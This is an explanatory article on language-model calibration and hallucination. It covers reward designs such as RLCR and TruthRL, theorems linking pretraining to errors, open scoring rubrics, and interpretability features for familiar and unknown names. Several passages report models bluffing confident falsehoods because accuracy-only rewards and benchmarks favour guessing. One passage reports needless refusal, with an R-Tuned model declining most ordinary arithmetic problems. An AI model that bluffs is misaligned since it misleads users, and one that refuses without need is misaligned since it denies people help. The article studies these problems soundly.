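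The researchers also trained a simple linear map from the assistant's final internal state to the base model's, to avoid running two models. The full version, which runs both, reduced calibration error by an average of 42.9% compared with the best other method that needs no answer key, and the linear map reduced it by 35.3%. The map's success suggests that much of the base model's uncertainty is still present inside the post-trained model.

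The repair is far from complete. For Llama 3.1 8B, the error fell from 17.3 to 3.1 points on TriviaQA, but only from 45.3 to 24.6 on Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into Google. This need not contradict the finding that base models are calibrated over meanings, because an average over tokens is a different quantity from the probability of a meaning. Suppose a base model gives the three tokens of a place name probabilities of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.95, where the last two are high because the first token nearly determines them. The average is 0.68, but the chance that the model would write the whole name is only 0.17. The method also requires the base model's weights, which the developers of most commercial chatbots do not release.

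**Rewarding honest confidence.** Damani and colleagues proposed in 2025 that RLVR should score the model's stated confidence along with its answer. Their method, called RLCR, subtracts a Brier score, the squared gap between the stated confidence q and the outcome (1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong). Suppose an answer has a probability p of being right. With equal weight on the two parts, the expected reward is

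p − [ p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² ] = p² − (q − p)².

The second term is zero when q = p and negative otherwise, so the model does best by stating the true probability. With p = 0.6, stating 60% scores 0.36 on average and stating 100% scores 0.20. The first term grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right, and in theory it doesn't have to trade accuracy for calibration.

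In practice, Ma and colleagues found some conflict between training a model to answer correctly and training it to state its confidence accurately. On their five sets of problems, RLCR reduced the error in stated confidence from 0.372 under ordinary GRPO to 0.139, while average accuracy slipped from 57.4% to 56.5%. Accuracy fell further on AIME 2024, from 40.0% to 32.8%, but that test has only 30 problems, so the drop amounts to about two of them. They attribute the lost accuracy to the conflict between the two goals during training. In an overconfident model, changes that make right answers more likely also tend to raise confidence, and changes that lower confidence tend to make right answers less likely.

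The paper's own method rewards the reasoning and answer tokens for correctness, as usual, and separately rewards the tokens that state the confidence for being close to a target. The target is halfway between the result of that attempt (1 or 0) and the success rate of the whole group of attempts at the same problem. This reduced the calibration error to 0.128. Accuracy was 60.8%, about the same as with GRPO when the model did not have to state its confidence. After ordinary GRPO, the AUROC for stated confidence had been 0.53, hardly better than chance at picking out the model's mistakes. On AIME 2024, the AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.91 with the new method.

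However, this target does not quite reward a model for stating its true chance of success. The reward falls with the absolute gap between the stated confidence and the target, which favours the target for the more common outcome over the average target. If a model solves a problem in 60% of attempts and cannot tell which ones succeeded, the target is 80% after a success and 30% after a failure, and the best single number to state is 80%. With a squared penalty, it would be 60%.

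## Why accurate text prediction still produces falsehoods

A language model trained only on true sentences can still write false ones. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since he was born in the autumn. Researchers call a plausible falsehood stated as fact a hallucination, and a model can produce this kind of hallucination even if nobody has ever published a wrong date.

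### Ignorance and variety in one distribution

A model that has never read Adam Kalai's birthday does best to give each of the 365 dates a probability of about 0.3%, whether it is completing "My birthday is" or "Adam Kalai's birthday is". In the first case, the spread reflects real variety, because different people write different dates, but in the second, only one date is right and the spread reflects the model's ignorance. The probabilities don't distinguish variety from ignorance, and sampling produces one definite date in either case.

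Text rarely continues with "I don't know", because people who don't know a birthday seldom start a sentence about it. When writers do admit ignorance, they are describing what they know, not what the model knows. If 30% of the people who answer a question say they don't know, an accurate predictor also says so 30% of the time and names an answer the other 70%, even if it has never seen the right one.

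Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, give the example of a sentence about a woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a named restaurant last Tuesday. A model could usefully suggest "sandwich" or "salad" after "tuna" on a phone keyboard. If the same model wrote whole sentences of this sort, it would almost always be making them up.

### From judging answers to writing them

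*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) is the published version of this argument. The argument has four steps and is based on the idea that writing valid answers is at least as hard as recognising them.

1. Divide the plausible answers to a prompt into a set of valid ones, V, and a set of errors, E. "I don't know" counts as valid.
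2. Set up a test called "Is it valid?". Half the items come from the same source as the training text, which by assumption contains no errors. The other half are random picks from E.
3. Let the language model take the test. If it gives an answer a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, count that as a verdict of "valid". Otherwise count it as "error".
4. Compare the share of wrong verdicts with how often the model writes errors itself. For any model,

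error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ.

The misclassification rate is the share of wrong verdicts. When the model cannot tell true answers from false ones, this rate is about 50%, so the first term is about 100%.

The ratio |V|/|E| allows for lucky guesses. If most plausible answers are valid, a model can write at random and seldom be wrong. For a birthday there are 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio is only 0.5%. (When a model faces many prompts, the formula uses the largest V and the smallest E.)

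The last term, δ, measures miscalibration on the answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. It is the gap between how often the model writes one of these answers and how often the source text contains one.

The proof treats the two kinds of wrong verdict separately. A false answer that the model accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate. When the model rejects some true answers, a small δ means that it writes rejected answers about as often as the source text does. Each rejected true answer has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they account for at most |V|/|E| of the model's total probability of writing a rejected answer, and the rest must come from errors.

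The table applies the formula to three models that have never seen Kalai's birthday, assuming that the source text always gives the right date.

| Model's answer | 2 × misclassification rate | δ | Lowest error rate the formula allows | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any date, with equal probability | 100% | 0% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Always 15 June | 100.3% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Always "I don't know" | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

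The model that spreads its probability evenly almost exactly matches the limit. The other two models avoid the limit by being miscalibrated, but only the one that abstains is truthful. Post-training often makes a model more confident in its leading answer, which makes it less calibrated but no more accurate about facts it never learned.

Pretraining tends to keep δ small for the same reason that it favours calibration generally. Kalai and colleagues show that if δ is not zero, the model could lower its loss by scaling the probabilities of all answers above the threshold up or down together. A small δ is a much weaker condition than full calibration because it concerns only one threshold. A model that gave every answer the same probability would meet it without having learned which answers are correct.

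### Facts that appear only once

To turn this into a prediction, researchers need to know how often a model will encounter a fact that wasn't in its training data. They can't list the missing facts, but they can estimate their share from the facts that are present, using a method that I. J. Good published in 1953 and based on an idea of Alan Turing's.

Suppose a corpus has ten sentences about birthdays. Four give Einstein's, three give Mozart's, and three come from obituaries of different people, each mentioned once. If we remove one sentence at random, the other nine still include its birthday unless it came from an obituary, which happens 30% of the time. The next sentence from the same source should therefore have about a 30% chance of giving a birthday that the corpus lacks.

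A calibrated model trained on this corpus should likewise give about 30% of its probability to birthdays outside the corpus. It has no evidence about those dates, and a random guess is wrong 364 times in 365, so about 30% of the birthdays it states will be false. The model could avoid this by only repeating the corpus, but then it would give zero probability to the next new obituary and have infinite loss on that sentence.

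Kalai and colleagues call the share of facts seen once the singleton rate, and prove that with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where N is the number of training examples. Their illustration is that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should be wrong on at least about 20% of birthday facts. The 20% is a share of the training examples, counting repeats, and not of the different people. In the ten-sentence corpus, three of the five people appear once, but the singleton rate is 30% and not 60%.

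The term with N accounts for bad luck in sampling, and it can be large. If the singleton rate is 20% and the model is perfectly calibrated, the guaranteed minimum error rate is only about 8% with a million examples and about 19% with a billion.

The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* explains why no training method can do better. Nothing in the training data depends on an unseen birthday, so the result would be the same if someone chose that birthday at random after training. The supplement also describes a calibrated model that memorises every fact it has seen and guesses evenly about the rest. Its error rate is close to the limit, so the limit could not be much higher.

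### Capitals, spelling and book titles

Country capitals are as arbitrary as birthdays, but every capital appears many times in a large corpus. The singleton rate is therefore close to zero, the formula gives no minimum error rate, and models rarely get capitals wrong. Spelling is easy because words follow patterns. A model may never have seen a particular misspelling, but it can still give "Greatings" a very low probability and "Greetings" a high one. Its misclassification rate is low, so its minimum error rate is low too.

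Some errors come from a model that cannot represent the pattern, however much text it reads. Kalai and colleagues use the example of a trigram model, an older design that predicts each word from the two before it. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind", and the same sentence about a man with "his mind". The last two words are "out of" in both cases, so the model gives both sentences the same distribution and is wrong at least half the time. (Counting letters is a modern example, which a later section covers.)

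The singleton account explains invented academic references less well. Authors publicise their work, so a paper's title tends to appear on web pages, CVs and reference lists. The singleton rate for titles should therefore be low, but invented references have been among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues point out that their account gives only a lower limit on errors, so other causes can add more. They suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

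In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) tested how much repetition in training text helps models recall references. They gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the titles and years of 9,108 papers from eight fields and asked for the authors. The error rate, which counted both invented and omitted names, was above 98% for rarely cited papers and below 37% for highly cited ones. They used citations to estimate how often a paper appears in training text. In two open training corpora, papers with fewer than five citations hardly appeared.

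The direction matches the theory's prediction, but the models had all been through post-training, and the prompt discouraged abstaining by asking only for names. Zhong and colleagues also found that models could often pick out authors from a list when they failed to name them. They conclude that most failures on obscure papers are failures to retrieve knowledge the models have. That would leave much of the problem unexplained by the singleton account, although choosing names from a list takes less knowledge than writing them.

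### Which premises matter

The theorem assumes training text without errors. Real text contains many, and a base model tends to repeat them, which should only raise its error rate.

The premise that facts follow no pattern matters more. A date of birth is close to random, but a surname can suggest where someone was born. If the surname narrows the birthplace to two equally likely countries, a calibrated model's guess will be right half the time, while its guess at a birthday will almost never be right. For facts that can be partly inferred, like birthplaces, the singleton rate overstates how often a model must be wrong.

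The theorem also assumes that each fact has only one wording. Kalai and colleagues meet this assumption for birthdays by fixing the format, and they expect more errors when wordings vary. The kind of calibration that matters also changes when a fact has several wordings. Kalai and Vempala define calibration over the information in a text instead of its tokens, because trigram models have well-calibrated token probabilities but mostly write gibberish. Nakkiran and colleagues' results support applying the theory to short factual questions that a base model answers directly, but give less support for applying it to answers that follow a chain of thought.

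Another premise is that users ask about topics in the same proportions as the training text discusses them. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when this premise is false. But a chatbot could make fewer errors if its users mostly ask about celebrities.

Finally, the model that comes close to the limit remembers everything it has read, but a real network does not. Guo and Li (2026) base a separate explanation on limited memory in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*. They assume perfect data and count every claim outside the training set as false, so a model that remembered the data exactly would never be wrong. They then ask how a model with too little memory should rate claims as true or false to minimise its loss.

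It might seem best to forget some facts, or to be unsure about all of them. Guo and Li prove that, when facts are random and rare among plausible claims, the best strategy is to give every fact the same high confidence, and to give that confidence to a fraction q of the false claims too. The memory needed per fact is

log₂(1/q) bits,

so each extra bit halves the share of false claims that the model accepts. Suppose the facts are 10,000 valid serial numbers of 13 digits. With 20 bits for each, the model would accept about one false number in a million, which sounds excellent. But there are ten trillion possible numbers, so it would accept roughly 9.5 million false ones. No confidence threshold could remove them without also removing the true ones.

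Guo and Li trained small networks on 15,145 random strings of letters, and some false strings scored as high as the real ones. They also fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model on 10,000 real book numbers (ISBNs) or random numbers. In these runs, the information in the model's scores was 14% to 22% above the theoretical minimum for the errors it made. The models in these tests judged claims rather than writing them, but the theory could explain why a model might invent references even though real ones appear many times in its training text.

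### Tests with small models

The singleton theory is hard to test on commercial models because outsiders cannot count the facts in their training data. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, therefore built their own datasets. They first trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before, on 10,000 film records. Each record listed an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They varied how often records repeated to set the singleton rate anywhere from 0% to 100%. As the singleton rate increased, the share of false records the models generated rose in a nearly straight line from about 0% to about 50%.

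A perfectly calibrated model should have reached nearly 100%. These models became less calibrated as the singleton rate rose, and poorer calibration lowers the limit, so the result is consistent with the theory. But Miao and Kearns used the formula as a guide to the direction of the effects and did not test it strictly. Kalai and Vempala, who developed the theory, reviewed the paper for the journal that published it.

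Miao and Kearns also fine-tuned four older language models, two versions of T5 and two of GPT-2, on invented biographies. Datasets with fewer singletons again led to fewer falsehoods. They then deliberately made the models miscalibrated by repeating a few training examples. Repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut the smallest T5 model's rate of false statements by about 40%. For GPT-2, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots, late repetition increased falsehoods, while early repetition reduced them by 8% to 10%.

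This supports the theory's claim that a model can trade calibration for fewer falsehoods, but the improvement is narrow. It was measured in biographies that the models wrote freely. Repetition makes a model assign high probability to some facts, so it writes about those more often and about poorly learned facts less often. When Miao and Kearns prompted the T5 model for particular facts, its accuracy stayed roughly where it had been before the repetition, while ordinary training continued to improve it slightly. A user who asks about someone obscure would therefore gain little. Miao and Kearns also warn that such a model may include the repeated facts too often.

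### Is giving up calibration enough?

In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) argue, in reply to Kalai and Vempala, that innovation rather than calibration forces a model to state falsehoods. They define innovation as the probability a model gives to statements that are not in its training data. If all the training data are true, a model can't state a falsehood without innovating. They prove that a model that innovates will almost always state falsehoods too. If at most K statements are true and |U| statements are absent from the training data, then on average at least a fraction 1 − K/|U| of the model's innovation is false.

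The proof assumes that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. A model that spreads its probability over many unseen statements will mostly produce false ones, because true ones are rare. If it instead concentrates its probability on one statement, it has no basis for picking a true one. For example, the model that always answered "15 June" was miscalibrated and still wrong.

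Das and Srivastava's assumption ignores everything a model can work out for itself. For example, a model that correctly adds two numbers it has never seen together is innovating without making an error. Kalai and Vempala exclude such rule-based facts from their theory for the same reason. Das and Srivastava's framework also has no notion of truth apart from the source text, so it counts a true statement as a hallucination if the source could never contain it.

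The experiments in *Innovation* used simple models trained on 2,350 customer reviews. The share of outputs that were new closely tracked the share that judges rejected, but the judges decided only whether a text could be a review, not whether it was true. Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback on a model's outputs, such as the feedback given in post-training, may reduce falsehoods while the model keeps innovating.

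### Validity and breadth

Researchers have also studied whether a model can write only valid text and still cover everything valid. Suppose a learner sees the numbers 4, 8 and 16 and must produce more numbers from the same unknown set. The set might be the powers of two, the multiples of four or all the even numbers. The number 32 is in all three sets, but 12 is wrong if the set is the powers of two. A learner that gives only powers of two, however, will never produce 12 or 6, even if the set is all the even numbers.

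*On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) describes an algorithm by Kleinberg and Mullainathan that receives more and more examples of an unknown language and eventually produces only valid new ones. The algorithm covers the language broadly at first but makes mistakes, and it later gives up breadth to avoid them. Kalai and colleagues summarise this line of work as showing that, for many classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid text or miss some valid text.

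*A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) argues for allowing a few errors, on the grounds that they make breadth possible and that a learner can keep them rare. These theories concern what a learner can achieve with unlimited examples, so they do not predict an error rate for any real chatbot. But they suggest that a developer who removes falsehoods by restricting a model to safe answers may also lose true answers the model could have given.

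### Whether falsehoods are inevitable

Several papers claim that hallucination is inevitable for every language model. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the best-known proof, which uses diagonalisation. The proof lists all computable models, then constructs a set of right answers under which model 1 is wrong on question 1, model 2 is wrong on question 2, and so on, so that every model on the list is wrong about something.

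The proof is valid for its own definition of hallucination, which *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) gives as any mismatch between a model's output and the true answer. By that definition, even "I don't know" is a hallucination. The proof also does not establish how often a model will be wrong. Hallucinations are inevitable but "can be made statistically negligible", according to the title of a paper by Suzuki and colleagues that *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) cites.

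Kalai and colleagues use a simple counterexample to reject the claim that falsehoods are inevitable. A program could look up a fixed list of questions in a database, use a calculator for sums, and answer "I don't know" to everything else. It would never state a falsehood. Their theorem allows this because the program is badly calibrated as a predictor of text. The theorem strongly constrains only models that remain close to calibrated, as base models tend to be. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, likewise explains that falsehoods are not inevitable because models can abstain. In a talk on the same work, also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala adds that post-training could in principle eliminate them.

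The counterexample is far less useful than a chatbot, which has to handle questions nobody listed in advance and determine which ones it can answer. Guo and Li's theory suggests that a model with limited memory will make mistakes in doing so. In their setting, as the number of plausible claims grows, such a model can avoid accepting any false ones only by rejecting the true ones too. A database avoids the problem because it can grow with the facts it stores, which Guo and Li give as a reason why letting a model look facts up reduces hallucination.

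## Guessing and admitting ignorance

A chatbot that lacks a fact can avoid stating a falsehood only if its network has some internal sign that the fact is missing and training has linked that sign to words such as "I don't know". A chatbot that has learned few facts may therefore mislead people less often than one that has learned many but makes up those it lacks.

Kalai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They asked each question once on its own and once with an instruction to give a best guess, since only correct answers would earn credit.

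| Model and prompt | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question alone | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, question alone | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without an instruction to guess, o4-mini answered more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini but made nearly four times as many errors. When told to guess, GPT-5-mini overtook it, so its lower score had come from declining more often rather than from having less knowledge. The instruction led GPT-5-mini to answer another 62% of the questions but raised its share of correct answers by only 5.8 percentage points, so most of its answers to questions it had previously declined were wrong.

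### What a guess is worth

Suppose a model's best answer to a question has a 30% chance of being right. A test that measures accuracy gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so guessing scores 0.3 points on average and declining scores 0. Even if a model guesses someone's birthday at random, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, it scores higher on average than if it says "I don't know".

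Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that declining to answer is never the best choice if it earns nothing and every question has at least one answer that earns the point. Whatever the test-taker believes, at least one answer must then have some chance of earning the point.

If each error costs 1 point, the same guess earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, and declining becomes the better choice. More generally, let p be the chance of being right and L the penalty for an error. A guess earns

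p − (1 − p)L,

which is above zero when

p > t, where t = L/(1 + L).

If a correct answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0, penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points for a wrong answer make a guess worthwhile only when it is more than 50%, 75% and 90% likely to be right, respectively. An examiner can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving partial credit for "I don't know" and 0 for an error. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 points, the threshold is 75%.

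Of ten prominent tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. One was SWE-bench, in which models repair software and a failed repair scores the same as admitting that no repair was found. The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies from 1 to 10. The grading instructions suggest 5 or 6 for a fair reply with factual errors but only 3 or 4 for a reply that does not help the user, so a wrong guess may still score higher than an admission of ignorance.

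Letting a model search the web makes it more accurate but doesn't remove the incentive to guess. When a search finds nothing, guessing still has a higher expected score than declining to answer.

### Stating the penalty in the question

The right penalty for an error depends on how much harm the error would do. Inventing the meaning of an acronym usually does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubrics", which put the rules for grading errors and abstentions in the question. A model can then limit its guessing to cases where an error would be harmless.

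A February 2026 test of the idea used Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all since succeeded by newer models. The test also included a simple check to reduce errors. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the program returned the first answer. Otherwise, it returned "I don't know".

The table shows the check's effect when the question stated no rubric. The published results give two figures, accuracy and accuracy minus errors, and the others are calculated from these by subtraction.

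| Model | Correct: alone | With check | Wrong: alone | With check | No answer: alone | With check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% | 1% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% | 7% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% | 4% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% | 33% | 46% |

The check removed between a third and about two-thirds of the errors, but it lowered every model's accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell by 10 percentage points and its error rate by 19. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check. If scoring had deducted more than about half a point per error, the check would have raised all four models' scores.

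The check misses any mistake that a model repeats. Post-training that concentrates a model's answers on a single option would make repeated mistakes more common.

Telling the models the rubric helped even without the check. With a penalty of 1 point, it raised their average scores by between 0.03 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.20 for Grok 4. In all but one case, the models also declined to answer more often as the stated threshold rose, but they still did not decline often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four had negative scores without the check, so a program that always wrote "I don't know" would have scored higher.

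With open rubrics, the check improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero. The result at zero doesn't show whether abstaining helps, because Kalai and colleagues changed the procedure there. Declining is pointless when errors carry no penalty, so the model instead picked the better of its two answers. Accuracy rose by 1 or 2 points, which shows that a second attempt helps.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that open rubrics also have a practical drawback. People seldom tell a chatbot how sure it should be before answering, so a model that responds well to a stated penalty may still misjudge whether to answer an ordinary question.

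### Do developers train for the scoreboard?

The incentive argument shows which behaviour a scoring rule rewards. It explains why chatbots bluff only if developers also follow the scores when they train models or choose which ones to release. Kalai and colleagues assert that developers do this through their choice of data, network designs and training methods, but the paper does not measure it. OpenAI is more careful in its summary of the work, saying that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but encourage developers to build models that guess.

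The experiment shows that adopting the check would lower a headline score, but it doesn't show that any developer rejected the check for that reason. Some developers have evidently accepted lower scores. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini although it was less accurate on SimpleQA than the older o4-mini, and Claude Opus 4.5 declined to answer a third of the questions even without the check. Anthropic has also published a "net score" that subtracts errors from correct answers.

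The argument is much stronger where the score is the training reward. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer factual questions in *TruthRL*, with a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". The model quickly stopped abstaining almost entirely. An RLVR reward that treats "I don't know" as a failure can therefore teach a model to bluff, even if nobody consults a leaderboard. How much of a commercial chatbot's bluffing comes from such rewards is unknown, because developers rarely publish their training rewards in enough detail.

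### Which calibration an assistant should keep

Kalai and colleagues write that well-aligned models should not hallucinate "and hence should be poorly calibrated". This seems to contradict much of the research on confidence, in which Nakkiran, Sanz-Guerrero and others treat the loss of calibration after post-training as damage to repair.

The two groups are measuring different things. In their theorem on base-model errors, Kalai and colleagues measure calibration by comparing a model's output with the text it learned from. By this measure, the model that replied "I don't know" in the earlier birthday example was as badly miscalibrated as it could be, even though it was truthful. But if that model were asked how likely 15 June was and answered 0.3%, its confidence would be accurate. An assistant should depart from the text it learned from while keeping its confidence accurate.

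Much of the evidence on calibration comes from multiple-choice tests, where the difference is easy to miss because the probability a model assigns to an answer's letter is also its confidence in that answer. GPT-4's worse calibration on such a test after post-training was therefore a real loss and had nothing to do with greater honesty about its ignorance.

In an earlier version of the work, Kalai and colleagues define a third quantity, behavioural calibration. For every stated threshold t, a behaviourally calibrated model answers when its chance of being right is above t and declines when that chance is below t. It never has to state a percentage. An auditor can ask the same questions at several thresholds and count the right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

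Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, turn the definition into two checks. At a threshold of 75%, at least 75% of the model's answers should be right, and fewer than 75% of the questions it declines should be ones it could have answered correctly. A model that declines every question passes the first check because it gives no answers, but it fails the second if it could have answered at least 75% of the questions correctly.

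Users need a model's confidence to match its accuracy, and they need the model to decline questions when it is too unsure. The second depends on the first. Suppose a model should answer only when it is at least 75% confident. If the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right only 60% of the time, it will answer many questions it should decline. But accurate confidence alone doesn't stop a model from stating falsehoods. A model that answers every question wrongly, with 0% confidence each time, has no calibration error.

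Some evidence suggests that chatbots already use their confidence this way. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's confidence, calculated from its rescaled output probabilities, was the best predictor of when it declined to answer. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline at a confidence of 77%, although the instructions gave no threshold. By the formula above, a model would have this threshold if errors were penalized about 3.3 times as heavily as right answers were rewarded. The change from declining to answering was gradual, over about 10 percentage points on either side of 77%.

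### Familiar names

To decline only the questions it can't answer, a network needs an internal representation of whether it has the relevant facts. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such a representation in Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

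They then used sparse autoencoders to find internal features that separated the two groups. One feature was active on names such as LeBron James and *12 Angry Men*. Another was active on "Wilson Brown", an invented player, and on "20 Angry Men". The same features separated the groups for all four kinds of name, and were clearest in the middle layers of the network.

Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base model, which nobody had trained to decline questions. They then altered the same features in the chat version and asked it 100 questions about unknown names of each kind. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the 2-billion-parameter model decline nearly all of them, and could even make it decline questions about a famous player. When they changed the weights so that the model could no longer represent the feature, it declined far less often. Post-training had apparently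 taught the model to decline by using features that already tracked whether a name was familiar. The effects were similar but weaker in a 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

The features also affect whether the network retrieves a fact. When the network answers a question about a player, certain parts of it called attention heads copy information from the player's name to the place where the answer will begin. These heads gave less weight to unknown names than to known ones, and strengthening the "unknown" feature reduced the weight they gave to known names.

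Recognising a name remained separate from reporting ignorance of it. When Ferrando and colleagues asked the model whether it was sure it knew a name, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. Strengthening the familiarity features changed this answer only slightly.

Anthropic reported in 2025 that its Claude models decline to answer by default. Its researchers traced how this works in Claude 3.5 Haiku by asking it which sport a person plays.

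1. The format of a conversation with a user activates a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the question.
2. An unfamiliar name, such as Michael Batkin, leaves them active, and the model apologises that it cannot find him.
3. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model writes "Basketball".

When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a sport for him, apparently at random. It also named a sport without this intervention when the prompt wasn't in the conversation format, continuing a sentence about Batkin with "Pickleball".

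The process goes wrong when a name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. His name had weakly activated the "known answer" features, which was enough to prevent a refusal, and the model then produced a plausible title from his field. Suppressing those features made it decline. It declined without any intervention when asked the same about a less well-known researcher.

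This mechanism explains why a chatbot may be more reliable about a stranger than about a minor celebrity, but it accounts for only part of the behaviour. Activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan, and the researchers often had to change features far beyond their normal strength to see an effect.

A network may have a signal about the answer as well as the name. In a chat version of Gemma, Ferrando and colleagues found a feature that tended to be more active just before wrong answers than before right ones. It separated the two with an AUROC of 0.73, where 0.5 is chance. In ordinary text, it responded to statements that something is undisclosed or under investigation. The researchers had excluded questions that the model declined to answer, so the network contained a sign of uncertainty in cases where it answered anyway.

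### Rewarding "I don't know"

If such signals exist, a reward that scores "I don't know" differently from a wrong answer should make the reply depend more on them. Wei and colleagues changed their reward so that a right answer scored +1, "I don't know" scored 0 and a wrong answer scored −1. They trained with GRPO, which compares a model's attempts at the same question with one another.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts, of which two decline and six are wrong. Under the original reward, all eight get −1, so the model learns nothing from them. Under the new reward, the average is −0.75. After GRPO's scaling, each attempt that declines scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes declining more likely. If one of the six wrong attempts had been right, it would have scored about +2.1, but each attempt that declined would still have scored about +0.7. Training makes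 declining less likely only when right attempts outnumber wrong ones, which matches the 50% threshold for a penalty of 1.

The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over four sets of factual questions, without access to documents.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| SFT on correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
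| SFT with "I don't know" for unknown questions | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| RL, declining earns −1 | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| RL, declining earns 0 | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

Compared with the reward that treats admitting ignorance as an error, the new reward lowered the share of wrong answers by 43 points and the share of right answers by 6. Both drops were larger for Qwen 2.5 7B, at 58 points for wrong answers and 10 for right ones.

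SFT on correct answers made the model bluff more, much as expected from the earlier work on unfamiliar facts. R-Tuning, the version of SFT that taught abstention, used "I don't know" as the example answer to any question the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. It reduced errors but also produced the worst case of needless refusal. The original model solved 83.0% of GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. After R-Tuning on factual questions, it declined 91.3% of the problems and solved 2.4%. The model trained with the three-way reward declined 2.7% and solved 84.6%.

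The difference may partly be because R-Tuning fixes its labels before training begins, and SFT then trains the model to imitate them without testing what it can do, whereas reinforcement learning keeps checking the model's own attempts. Wei and colleagues suggest that the fixed labels explain why adding the same information about unknown questions to their three-way reward did not improve it.

Varying the reward for declining to answer shows how much a model loses by being cautious. If a right answer scores +1, a wrong one −1 and declining scores a, then guessing has the higher expected reward when the chance of being right, p, is above (1 + a)/2. Wei and colleagues tried three values of a, this time giving Llama retrieved documents to read.

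| Reward for declining | Implied threshold | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the threshold from 50% to 75% reduced right answers by 6.1 points and wrong answers by 3.6 points. About 63% of the answers given up would therefore have been right, and a model with a 75% threshold ought to decline answers with a 63% chance of being right. Wei and colleagues describe the result as excessive abstention, but whether such a refusal is needless depends on how much an error would harm the user.

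Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for declining to answer gives the best balance. This is unsurprising, because their main score, accuracy minus errors, follows the same rule as that reward. If the score also gave half a point for declining, the model trained with a reward of +0.5 would score higher, at 51.6 against 49.2.

Ideally, one model would adjust to whatever threshold the user states. Wu and colleagues tried to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct to do this. Each math problem came with a random threshold, and the reward used the matching penalty for wrong answers. In early experiments of up to 60 training steps, the model declined to answer about equally often at every threshold, and too often even when wrong answers carried no penalty. An open rubric may therefore be a poor way to train a small model, even if it works well as an instruction to a large one.

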